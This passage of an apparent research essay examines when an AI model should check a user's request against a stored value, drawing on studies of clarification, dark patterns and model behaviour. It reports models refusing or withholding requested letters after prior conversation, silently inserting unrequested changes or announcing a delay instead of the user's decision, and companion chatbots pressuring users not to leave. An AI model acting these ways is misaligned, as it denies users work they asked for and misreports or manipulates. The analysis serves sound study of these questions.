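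The method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. In one series of guessing games with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, while the best alternative scored 3.65. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 compared with 2.28, and with a penalty of 0.20, it scored −0.96, below the 0 it would have scored by never asking. A model with accurate estimates shouldn't do worse on average than one that never asks, so this model was probably overestimating how useful its questions would be. A confirmation question that wears out Dana's attention also carries a high penalty, so developers should be wary of letting a model estimate the question's value unaided.

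Other methods reward a question for the information it brings, regardless of the stakes. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions whose answers made it more confident of the user's true goal. This raised success on customer service tasks by 3.7% on average and added 0.3 steps. The approach works reasonably well where every task matters equally. But when a lapse is 31% likely, a perfectly reliable answer removes 0.89 bits of uncertainty whether the question is about the eggs or the £5,000 gift, so the reward doesn't favour asking about the gift.

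Zhang and colleagues tested a rule, adapted from Dong and colleagues' work, that also compared expected information with a fixed threshold. In customer service, it scored 47.4, slightly below the 49.4 for unlimited asking, and required slightly more attention. This is evidence against using information alone, but not against Dong and colleagues' original method, which also accounts for the stakes.

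### Mistakes that the user can correct later

The value of asking also depends on what happens if the assistant gets it wrong. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that compares asking now with acting now and letting the user correct it. In simulated cooking tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask. It also asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, it was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when simulated users could correct its answers.

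The case for asking Dana depends more on the midnight deadline than on the size of the gift, because L is smaller when a mistake is easier to correct. If the sanctuary's donor extended the offer to the end of the month, Dana could cancel tonight and restore the gift tomorrow with the matching funds intact. If that lowered L from 50 to 5, the asking threshold would rise from 0.11 to 0.63, and the assistant should cancel without asking.

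Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also prove that information never makes the expected outcome worse, leaving aside the burden of asking. An assistant can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. The proof assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, but a confirmation question can also change what the user does. If a lapse is 2% likely, asking about the gift saves an average of 0.4 by catching lapses and loses an average of 1.96 by putting Dana off, so it would do harm even if answering took no time. With the original catch and put-off rates, this is true whenever p is below 0.09.

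Most methods in these studies are for clarifying questions, and the simulated users usually know what they want and answer accurately. If confirmation questions worked that well, h would be 1 and d would be 0. The threshold would then be 0.25 for the eggs and 0.01 for the gift, and at 31% the assistant should ask about both. A developer who borrows such a method without adjusting for how people answer will build an assistant that asks far too often.

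### When answers are wrong more often in one direction

Hossain and colleagues do allow for wrong answers. In their work on the CAPTURE memory system, they prove a theorem about an assistant that must decide whether a new claim about a user is genuine or planted by an attacker. The assistant should ask when the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is lower than the error rate of deciding alone. If it accepts a claim it thinks is 31% likely to be planted, its error rate is 31%. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05 and the answer is wrong 10% of the time, the total is 0.15, which is below 0.31, so it should ask.

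This is a special case of the rule for Dana. Suppose both mistakes are equally bad (L = G = 1) and the answer is wrong at the same rate e for lapses and genuine updates (1 − h = d = e). The expected loss from asking is then c + e, whatever p is.

The assumption that answers err equally often in both directions poorly fits a person in a temper. With a catch rate of 0.4, people wrongly confirm 60% of their lapses but wrongly abandon only 10% of their genuine updates. The theorem also requires an error rate below 50%, and the 60% rate exceeds that limit. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis fails if the two rates differ, because the loss from asking then depends on p.

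For example, suppose L and G are both 1 and asking a question adds a loss of 0.05. A developer tests the question on requests of which 10% are lapses and finds that 15% of the answers are wrong. The developer applies the theorem with that single error rate and concludes that asking is best when p is between 0.20 and 0.80. With the two separate error rates, the correct range is 0.30 to 0.57. The assistant would start asking when p is still too low, and it would keep relying on Dana's answer at high values of p, where that answer is least reliable. At p = 0.7, the expected loss is 0.50 from asking and 0.30 from holding.

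The assumption is more reasonable for planted messages, which the theorem is mainly about, because Dana will rarely deny writing a message she wrote or claim to have written one she didn't.

Hossain and colleagues also point out that their definition of a genuine change depends partly on what the user confirms. By that definition, if Dana says "yes" while furious, she has made a genuine change, so her answer can hardly be wrong. They take the theorem to show that a question can make better decisions possible, and don't treat it as evidence about how accurately people answer. Their replay of real users' histories doesn't test that accuracy either, because it used the users' stored labels to answer every question without error.

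### How people decide whether to ask

If people balance uncertainty against stakes when they help each other, Dana may expect an assistant to do the same. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether people do this.

In the first, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?" The bar had four or eight drinks, and the customer either probably wanted one type, such as soft drinks, or was equally likely to want either of two types. When there were eight drinks, participants were more likely to ask what the customer wanted if they were unsure. When there were four, uncertainty had no detectable effect on how often they asked, but unsure participants were more likely to list every drink.

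The second experiment, with 120 people, was about instructions, such as a friend saying "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to act, ask or do something else, on a scale from 0 to 100.

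Going from no uncertainty to a little raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Higher stakes raised it by only an estimated 4.5 points. People responded to both factors, as they should under the formula for Dana, but they seemed to react mainly to whether there was any doubt, so an assistant that copied them would ask about eggs too often.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain the bar results with *expected regret*, the average amount by which the best available action falls short of what someone with full information would achieve. In their model, a person is more likely to ask when expected regret is higher. At p = 0.31, the expected regret of complying is 0.62 for the eggs and 15.5 for the gift, so asking is also more likely for the gift in their model. But the model assumes that the answer gives complete information, and it doesn't include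 a put-off rate. The experiments also didn't vary how burdensome it was to ask.

Participants rated the reply "Why should I do that?" as much less likely than either following an instruction or asking for missing details. The researchers think people would hear that reply as a challenge, which is a reason to be careful with confirmation questions. "Do you still want to cancel?" is more polite, but Dana's instruction was as clear as an order to open the only cabinet in the room, so there was nothing to clarify.

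### Whether anyone can measure what a value is worth

A critic could object that the calculation depends on L and G, and that nobody can say how many needless questions a hen's welfare is worth. Tsvilodub and colleagues likewise see "no obvious common currency" for comparing wasted time with breaking down the wrong door, which may be irreversible. *Proactive Service Agents* recommends either fixing the weights for different harms in advance or reporting the harms separately. Separate reports are useful to someone evaluating an assistant, but the assistant has to decide what to do about Dana's gift before midnight.

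The calculation requires less information than the objection suggests. L measures how much Dana would mind, on reflection, if the assistant acted on her lapse, not what a hen's life is worth. Only the proportions between L, G and c matter, because doubling all three doesn't change the threshold. Dana could supply rough proportions by saying which mistake would be worse, and by how much.

A developer who sets the threshold directly, without choosing L and G, is still judging how bad each error is. Horvitz let users set LookOut's thresholds without stating any values, and noted that such a threshold still implies some. If h is 0.4, d is 0.1 and answering takes negligible effort, a developer who has the assistant ask whenever a lapse is at least 1% likely is treating a lapse as about 25 times as bad as a blocked update. A developer who sets the threshold at 50% is treating a lapse as a quarter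 as bad as a blocked update. Writing down L and G at least lets other people dispute them.

Rough estimates may also be enough. Suppose each of Dana's figures for L and G could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The threshold for the eggs would never fall below 0.35, so at 31% the assistant should buy them in every case. The threshold for the gift could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.32. The assistant should ask across nearly all of that range. It should comply only if L is close to its lowest value and G is close to its highest.

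The objection is stronger for values that people refuse to trade off. If Dana regards the gift as a promise, she may say that no number of needless questions would be as bad as breaking it. L then has no finite value, and the assistant should ask no matter how unlikely a lapse is. That might be acceptable for one promise, but an assistant that treated every line of her profile this way would question her constantly.

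The assistant may also guess badly for particular people. Losing £5,000 is an inconvenience to some users and means missing the rent for others, and someone who has just lost a job may not have told the assistant. G is then much larger than the assistant thinks, and the assistant will ask when it should comply. Users could avoid some of these errors by setting a limit in ordinary terms, such as "check with me before you cancel anything over £500". The assistant could then follow that instruction instead of estimating how much the money matters to them.

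## Wording the question, and alternatives to asking

The asking threshold is based on a fixed catch rate and a fixed put-off rate, but an assistant can change both by how it words the question. It can also do something milder instead of asking, such as carrying out the request and making the result easy to reverse.

### What to put in the question

The assistant should quote Dana's earlier value in her own words, "put animal welfare before price", because a paraphrase such as "you put animals first" is broader than what she wrote. The exact line also lets her see at once whether she was thinking of something else when she wrote it, such as meat.

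This advice rests mostly on design judgement. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, many people corrected a choice after seeing it beside a rule they had endorsed, but that doesn't show the exact words matter. Yang's participants sent slightly fewer cancellation letters when the assistant cited their own top reason than when it cited nothing specific, but that difference could be due to chance. If using people's own words does influence them more, it may also deter more people who meant what they said.

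There is better evidence for giving both options equal weight, from research on website cookie consent notices. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports two experiments that differed only in which answer the design favoured. The design made little difference when it favoured agreeing, because many people agreed to everything anyway. About ten times as many people changed their choices when it favoured refusing.

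Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) tested such designs on people's own computers, using a browser extension that varied the cookie notices they saw. Hiding an option behind an extra click had the largest effect, and purely visual changes had smaller ones. An assistant should therefore focus more on putting "cancel" and "keep" both one tap away than on the colour of its buttons. People probably care more about £5,000 than about cookies, so the effects on Dana could be smaller.

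The buttons should also give Dana the words for either answer. Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, asked people in a laboratory to unlock their phones and hand them over. They told some participants that they could refuse, and gave others words for refusing, such as "I'd rather not". In two experiments with 497 people in total, those given the words felt 0.3 to 0.5 points freer to refuse on a seven-point scale. Slightly fewer of them handed over their phones (70% compared with 80% in the first experiment, and 78% compared with 83% in the second), but those differences could be due to chance.

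Refusing a person face to face is harder than refusing a chatbot, so the benefit for Dana may be small. Still, labeling the options "Cancel the gift" and "Keep the gift" is better than labeling them "Yes" and "No" and then assuring her that the choice is hers.

No experiment here directly tests whether the assistant should ask for reasons. A reason would help it decide whether to change the profile, so it could let Dana give one if she wants to. But if she had to give a reason to cancel the gift and none to keep it, cancelling would take an extra step, and the cookie experiments suggest that extra steps change what people choose.

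### Asking once

The formula for the threshold is a poor guide to when the assistant should stop asking. In the original gift example, the chance of a lapse is 31%, the catch rate is 40%, the put-off rate is 10% and the asking threshold is 0.11. If Dana confirms, the chance of a lapse falls to 23%, which is still above the threshold, so under the formula the assistant would ask again. The chance is 17% after a second "yes" and 12% after a third. The assistant would stop only after the fourth question, by which time 34% of the people who meant their request would have given up.

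That calculation assumes that every question works as well as the one before it. But someone who has just confirmed in a temper will probably confirm again, so a second question should catch fewer lapses. The formula also leaves out a better reason to stop. The assistant asked because it didn't know which of Dana's two statements to follow, and now she has told it. Unless something new happens, such as the donor extending the deadline, the assistant should accept her answer.

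In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) similarly recommend accepting every answer to a clarifying question as final and never asking "just to confirm". They used an AI tool to look for recurring mistakes in 600 conversations between GPT-5.4 and simulated users, and turned the results into instructions, including this one. Simulated users don't get annoyed, though, so the study doesn't show how much real people mind a second question.

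### Three versions of the question

A neutral question about the gift might read:

> Your profile includes the line "put animal welfare before price". If I cancel tonight's gift, you keep the £5,000 and the sanctuary loses the matching funds, which expire at midnight. Should I cancel the gift or let it go ahead? If you don't answer by 11:45, I'll cancel it as you asked.

Two buttons of the same size, "Cancel the gift" and "Keep the gift", appear below the question. Dana can see from the question what each side gains or loses, and she knows what will happen if she puts the phone away. The wording isn't perfectly neutral, because any reminder of animal welfare favours keeping the gift, but without the reminder she couldn't see why the assistant is asking.

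A leading version might read:

> Since you put animals first, you'll probably want to keep tonight's gift. The sanctuary will lose £10,000 if you cancel. Are you sure?

Here the buttons are a large "Keep my gift" and a small grey "Other options". The £10,000 is accurate, since it includes the matching funds, but half of it is Dana's own money, and the message doesn't mention that she would keep that half if she cancelled. The assistant also predicts her answer and makes her look for the way to cancel. A developer who checked the message only for false statements might well approve it.

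A shaming version might read:

> You told me that animals mattered to you. Do you really want to take £5,000 away from them tonight?

The buttons are "No, I'll keep my word" and "Yes, I care more about money". But Dana may need the money for rent, and she never gave her word. To cancel, she has to agree to an insulting description of herself.

Shopping websites use the same trick on people who decline an offer. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), which examined about 11,000 of these sites, calls it *confirmshaming* and classes it as asymmetric because shame makes one option harder to choose than the other. Confirmshaming is a type of dark pattern, a term *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) uses for interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse or manipulate users, or make it hard for them to express what they want. A language model could write a shaming question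 without any designer intending it, and the effect on Dana would be the same.

Shaming may not work. Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility* (2023) describes an analysis of 26 studies with more than 7,500 participants, which found that making people feel responsible for a wrong was not effective. Guilt worked better when people could still change the outcome and the message proposed a way to do so. The question about the gift both blames Dana and offers her a button that puts things right. It may insult her without changing her mind. If it does work, it will deter someone who needs the money at least as well as someone who lost her temper, which raises the put-off rate along with the catch rate.

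### When a question holds someone back

Companion apps, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, show how far this kind of pressure can go. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how these apps reply when a user says goodbye. Like Dana, the user has just announced a decision, and in this case the company usually earns more if the user stays.

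The researchers had GPT-4o hold short conversations with six popular chatbot apps and then say goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with a plain farewell or with one of five pleas taken from the real apps, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the pleas or a plain reply and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

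| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm and forbids them to go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

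The promise of "one more thing" kept people chatting longest, and they minded it no more than a plain goodbye. It worked by making them curious. The researchers found no sign that guilt or enjoyment kept them there, although guilt might matter more in a longer relationship than in one chat.

Many people also stayed to be polite. In 250 conversations that continued after a plea, three quarters of participants repeated that they were leaving, and 43% replied courteously. Even when the chatbot had "grabbed" them by the arm, 44% were courteous.

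Only a minute or two of chat was at stake, and the experimenters had told participants when to say goodbye, so some may not have wanted to leave. A promise of "one more thing" also invites a reply. The results show that people can be held back by messages they hardly object to, but not that a plea would change a decision about £5,000. A developer therefore can't conclude from a lack of complaints that a confirmation question is fair.

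An assistant could easily use the same hook by accident, by saying "Before I cancel, there's something you should know about tonight's gift." Dana would have to keep talking to find out what it is. The assistant should mention the matching funds in the question itself, so she can answer with one tap.

A confirmation question holds someone back when it makes one answer harder to give than the other. Developers can check for this by testing the opposite request. Suppose Dana's profile also included the rule "keep £2,000 in savings", and she asked to double her gift, which would break it. If the assistant questions her when she cancels the gift but not when she doubles it, it is favouring the sanctuary, or whoever earns a fee on donations, over Dana.

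### Complying and mentioning the conflict

For a request like Dana's egg order, the assistant can give the same information in a notice instead of asking a question: "I've ordered the cheapest eggs, which are from caged hens. You can change the order until 8 p.m." If Dana did want the cheapest eggs, she doesn't have to do anything.

Suppose reading a notice counts as a loss of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for answering a question. Suppose also that 30% of people who lapsed change the order in time, and that the notice deters nobody from a genuine update. With a 31% chance of a lapse, the average loss for the eggs is 0.53 with a notice, 0.62 if the assistant says nothing and 1.01 if it asks. On these figures, a notice is worthwhile once a lapse is more than 17% likely, while the threshold for asking about the eggs is 70%. Dana would still tire of notices about every purchase, so the assistant should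 keep them short and omit them when a lapse is unlikely.

An assistant can handle other doubts the same way, by stating an assumption and carrying on. Dutta and colleagues compared this with asking the user, using questions such as "How many goals did Ronaldo score?", where "Ronaldo" could mean either of two footballers. A simulated user had one meaning in mind and corrected the model whenever it assumed the other.

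GPT-5.4 usually answered without asking for clarification, and made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation. When instructed to clarify every ambiguity before answering, it made only 0.28, but the conversations were more than twice as long. It also asked an average of 1.83 questions per conversation that it had already asked or that the user had already settled, and it got slightly fewer answers right, 60% compared with 63%.

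The instructions that came out of the 600 conversations worked better than either approach. They told the model to ask about real ambiguities, follow standard conventions without asking, and put all its questions in one message. With them, 39% of conversations had no wrong assumptions and no repeated or irrelevant questions, compared with 32% when the model had no special instructions and 25% when it always asked. On a chart-drawing task, always asking worked better than having no special instructions, but the new instructions worked best.

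These results probably make assumptions look safer than they are, because the simulated user noticed every wrong one. Dana may not read the notice about the hens until she opens the box.

### Undo

Interface designers have preferred undo to confirmation for decades. Donald Norman pointed out in the 1980s that someone who tells a computer to delete the wrong file will usually confirm it, because they are sure they want to delete a file and don't check which one. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, argued that people soon confirm by habit, so the confirmation no longer protects them. Both recommended letting people reverse their actions.

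An undo option also suits a lapse caused by anger. Dana would have to answer a confirmation question while she is still furious, but she can use an undo button after she calms down. If she cancels the gift at three in the afternoon, she has nine hours to restore it.

For the gift, an undo button can be better than a question even if it catches fewer lapses, because the question also stops some people who meant to cancel. Assume again that the notice counts as a loss of 0.1 and deters nobody. If the chance of a lapse is 31% and a question catches 40% of lapses, complying and offering an undo button is better than asking when people reverse more than about 29% of their lapses in time.

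If Dana cancels at 11:50 p.m., the undo button is of little use, because she has only ten minutes to calm down before the gift's deadline. Undo doesn't help when people regret an action only after they can no longer reverse it. Late in the evening, asking her may therefore be better, even if she is in no mood to answer carefully.

People who work together often act first and check afterwards. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined 100 conversations in which pairs of people built structures from blocks in a version of Minecraft. One person could see the design and gave instructions, and the other placed the blocks. When an instruction contained an unclear phrase such as "the previous one", the builders hardly ever asked what it meant. They placed a block and then asked a question such as "like that?" They did ask about the plan itself,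 for example whether to repeat a pattern on the other side.

Language models given the same conversations were more likely than the builders to ask about the unclear phrase before acting, and less likely to ask about the plan. Asking would sometimes have saved work. For example, one builder acted on "the same thing on the other side" and then had to make extensive changes, while a model asked which way to mirror the blocks.

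The builders' habit made sense because they could move a block again in seconds and their partner was watching. An assistant can do the same with a grocery basket that Dana is about to review, but it shouldn't with a payment she won't see until her next bank statement.

### Delaying a step that can't be undone

Some actions can't be reversed but can be postponed. Many email programs wait a few seconds before sending a message so that the user can "undo" it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, suggests a similar approach for reversible actions, with either a short countdown during which the user can stop the assistant or an undo afterwards. A few seconds is enough time to notice a wrong address, but not for someone upset by a bad bank statement to calm down.

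If Dana asks the assistant to send the sanctuary an angry email, the assistant could offer to send it in the morning. She should be able to send it immediately with one tap, and the assistant must tell her about the delay. Otherwise it would be quietly disobeying her, like the assistant in Yang's experiment that wrote a different letter from the one people requested.

Delaying the cancellation of the gift has no advantage over letting Dana undo it. The assistant could wait until 11:45 to cancel, or cancel now and let her restore the gift until midnight. Either way she has the evening to reconsider, but if the app crashes at 11:40, the assistant will have followed her instruction only if it cancelled immediately. Delay is more useful for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a message or deleting the only copy of a file.

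### Saving questions for later

The assistant can also buy the eggs without comment and ask in a weekly review: "You chose the cheapest option four times this week. Should I change the line about animal welfare in your profile, or leave it?" By then Dana is no longer busy shopping, and she has to answer only one question instead of four. The assistant can also infer more about her values from four similar choices than from one.

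A weekly review can't undo harm that a lapse has already done, so it suits small, repeated decisions but not the gift. It could also become another list that people approve without reading, particularly if it has twenty items. I don't know of any experiment that compares a weekly review with separate questions.

In longer tasks, assistants should ask some questions early. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful. The researchers removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and let AI agents start work. They then supplied the information between 10% and 90% of the way through, and recorded how often an agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

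On one set of tasks using software tools, the agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned a missing goal after 10% of the work. That fell to 50% if they learned it after 30% of the work and to 39% after 70%, about the same as the 40% when they never learned it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly. It raised success from 33% to 46% if it came early and to 36% if it came halfway through.

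Gulati and colleagues write that an agent does worse with an answer in the second half of a task than with no answer, but their own results for code repair don't fit this. On those tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. The groups were small, but it seems safer to conclude that late answers are often less useful than early ones, rather than harmful.

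The models timed their questions badly when left to decide for themselves. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Suppose Dana wants the cheapest possible menu for a weekend with thirty guests. Her rule about animal welfare would affect every dish, so before planning anything, the assistant should ask whether the rule still applies. It can wait until the menu is finished to ask which supermarket she prefers.

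### Agreeing in advance

Dana could also decide beforehand how the assistant should handle contradictions. Besides setting a limit such as £500, she might tell it to follow her latest instruction about groceries. She could also say what to do if she doesn't answer, so that it wouldn't have to guess at midnight.

Yan tested whether rules written in advance settle later decisions. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Some participants approved or refused each action, and others judged only those that a model had flagged. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading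 private information.

The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and 16 of them chose it for all four of their rules. Most decisions therefore came back to them during the day, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who wrote no rules and judged every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones. Overall, the share of unrequested actions blocked was about 20 percentage points lower among the rule-writers. They answered 11 prompts on average instead of 18, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing rules was included.

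The two approval rates aren't fully comparable, because rule-writers saw a prompt only if they had chosen "ask", but that can't explain the whole gap. For spending money, 31 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask", and 19 of them approved the lounge pass. Even if the other four would all have refused it, the approval rate would be 54%, compared with 32% among the people who judged every action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show whether that is the reason. Participants in every group reported a high degree of control.

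Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake, either. All 31 rule-writers asked about phoning the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, which few people would regret. The money and messages involved were also imaginary.

The result is still a reason to be wary of rules like "check with me first". Such a rule only postpones the decision to a moment when Dana may be busy or angry, even though it feels cautious. A rule protects her from a lapse only if it sets in advance what the assistant will do, as the programmer's rule against finished code did. For example, Dana could tell the assistant to hold any angry email until morning, whatever she says that night.

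Few people can write good rules for situations they haven't faced. Yan suggests that an assistant could instead look for patterns in a user's answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm. If Dana has chosen cheap eggs three times, the assistant could offer to stop applying the welfare line to eggs. If she agrees, it never has to ask about eggs again, and her rule still covers everything else she buys.

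## Getting language models to ask at the right moment

Once a developer has set a threshold and worded the question, the model still has to ask Dana about the gift but not about the eggs. Most models do this badly without further work. Some resist a clear instruction because it conflicts with an earlier conversation, and many keep acting on an old preference after the user has hinted that it no longer holds.

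### Letters that models wouldn't write

Yang's second study tested models instead of people. A program played an executive who had removed a senior technical employee, Alex, four months earlier, and it discussed that decision with each model for ten rounds. In one version the executive remained sure that removing Alex was right, in another the executive wavered, and in a third the executive came to see it as a mistake. The executive then reversed course, asking for an email offering Alex the job back in the first two versions and for an announcement that the company would fill the job from outside in the third.

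Yang ran each version 15 times with each of six models.

| Model | Wrote the letter | Held it back with a question or objection | Refused outright | Letters with unrequested changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 | 38 | 3 | 3 of 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 2 | 17 | 9 of 26 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 8 | 3 | 13 of 34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 | 0 | 29 of 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 of 45 | 0 | 1 | 8 of 44 |
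| GPT-5.5 | 45 of 45 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 45 |

Five of the models (all but Gemini) also received the same requests with no conversation before them, and they wrote all 130 letters, so the earlier conversation must have caused the resistance. Claude resisted both taking Alex back and ruling it out, so it wasn't simply acting on a fixed opinion about Alex. Kimi and GLM mostly objected to taking Alex back and usually agreed to rule it out, which suggests that their view of the decision also played a part.

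Claude typically withheld the letter until the executive explained what had changed or agreed to reconsider. Across all models, 44 of the 49 replies of this kind cited the user's earlier statements. These replies resemble a confirmation question, but a draft does no harm until someone sends it. The model could have written the letter and added its doubts underneath without any loss to the executive.

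The altered letters are harder to notice. DeepSeek almost never withheld anything, but it inserted apologies, self-blame or conciliatory language into 28 of its letters. An executive who skimmed the draft might have sent Alex an admission of fault that nobody had decided to make. A developer who counted only refusals and questions would have rated this model nearly perfect.

In another test, a founder spent ten turns working through concerns about taking a company public, decided during the conversation to keep it private, and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision. Another 45 contained no usable email, and 36 contained one that announced a pause or delay instead. GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.5 in this test, wrote that kind of email in 13 of its 15 runs. Asking for confirmation would have been easier to justify here than in Alex's case, because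 the founder had only just changed course, but changing the message without saying so is the quiet disobedience that Dana would find hardest to detect.

Ten rounds of argument about one decision give a model much more history than the single line in Dana's profile. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) tested something closer to that line by giving three models a stored writing preference and a rewriting request whose explicit requirements ruled it out. In one task, for example, the request required exact quotations, which conflicted with the preference. Of 576 replies, 524 met the request and only 21 followed the preference at the request's expense, 19 of them from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A stored line therefore seems to influence models much less than a long discussion does. These preferences concerned style, though, and people may expect an assistant to take "put animal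 welfare before price" more seriously than a liking for informal prose. The study also didn't examine whether models should ask.

### Acting on a preference that no longer holds

Models make the opposite mistake when the user changes without announcing it. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of a user who tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food. This establishes a preference, which becomes uncertain when she later talks about trying nearby bakeries and is revised when she eventually says that she now likes sweet things.

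The researchers distinguished five strategies an assistant can use. They asked three people which replies they preferred in each of 500 such dialogues, in five languages.

| Strategy | Preference established | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit: act on the stated preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Elicit: ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm: check that the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
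| Hedge: offer options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate: adapt to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Hardly anyone wanted the assistant to check a settled preference. When the preference was uncertain, confirming was the most popular choice, but by a margin too small to mean much. Dana's requests are closest to the last column, because she has since said something that conflicts with her profile. About a quarter of the choices in that column were to confirm, and slightly more were to simply adapt.

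That is weak support for asking Dana. It may also overstate how much people want to be asked, because the judges read other people's conversations and didn't have to answer the questions. The figures also combine conversations with different stakes, and someone who would be annoyed by a question about pastries might be grateful for one about £5,000.

Dey and colleagues then tested eight models on 25,006 turns of simulated conversation. They counted a reply as suitable if its main strategy was one that people commonly chose in that situation. The models' replies were suitable 83% of the time when a preference was established, but only 37% when it was uncertain and 48% when the user had revised it. In those last two situations, more than half of the replies still relied mainly on the old preference. GPT-5.4 did best, with 62% of its replies suitable when the preference was uncertain and 68%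 when it had been revised.

The same models were much better at recognising a suitable reply. When they had to pick one of four ready-made replies, two of which were suitable, they chose well in 82% of uncertain cases and 84% of revised ones. They could also write such replies when the researchers told them which strategy to use, following it on 95% of turns. The failure lies in choosing a strategy unaided while writing a reply.

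Models show the same gap when questions are missing information. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of which had more than one reasonable meaning. For example, the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the film. When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked only to answer, they almost always did so, and even the models that asked most often included a clarifying question in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

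Part of that gap arises because many models, when asked to judge, wrongly labeled clear questions as ambiguous too. A model that asked the user a question whenever it would have applied that label would be tiresome. The models are also fairly old, and the newest one from OpenAI is GPT-4.1.

More recent agents still ask few questions. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models a simulated phone with 26 apps, a log of 3,051 things its owner had done, and 130 incomplete requests such as "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The log shows which restaurant is usual, but only the owner knows how many people are coming. Tasks left out an average of 0.89 details that only the owner knew, and the agents asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. Claude Opus 5 asked the most and still obtained only 44% of what it needed.

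Qwen3.8-27B often raised the question "should I ask?" in its written reasoning, but then gave reasons to guess and did so. In other cases, the agent didn't recognize that there was a decision to make. For example, one agent booked a round trip on whatever dates the app had filled in.

Giving the agents more of the owner's history reduced needless questions, but it also reduced some necessary ones. The share of missing details that Qwen3.8-27B obtained by asking fell from 33.6% with no history to 21.2% with all of it. Su and Cardie also found that models asked less when they had background passages to read, even when those passages didn't settle what the user meant. A long value profile could have the same effect on Dana's assistant, by leading it to act as if it had enough information.

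### Why the same assistant can ask too much and too little

Yang's models relied too heavily on old information about users even after a clear instruction, while Dey and colleagues' models did so by missing subtler signs of change. The first error leads to too many objections and the second to too few questions. A developer who tries to fix either error by making the model generally more or less willing to ask will make the other worse.

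One plausible explanation is that models respond to how conspicuous a conflict is, rather than to the stakes or the chance of a lapse. A request to rehire Alex, after ten rounds about why Alex had to go, is much easier to notice than a mention of a bakery. Consistent with this, the phone agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when the owner's preferred option was unavailable, which is an obstacle on the screen, but handled preferences less well when the owner's recent behaviour had gradually shifted. If this is right, Dana's assistant would question her about the eggs, where the clash with her profile is obvious, but might overlook a gift that conflicts with her values less obviously.

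None of these studies tested that explanation directly, and models also differ in how much they ask. Claude models asked the most in several of the studies. GPT models never withheld a letter about Alex, but they can ask many questions when an agent task is missing details.

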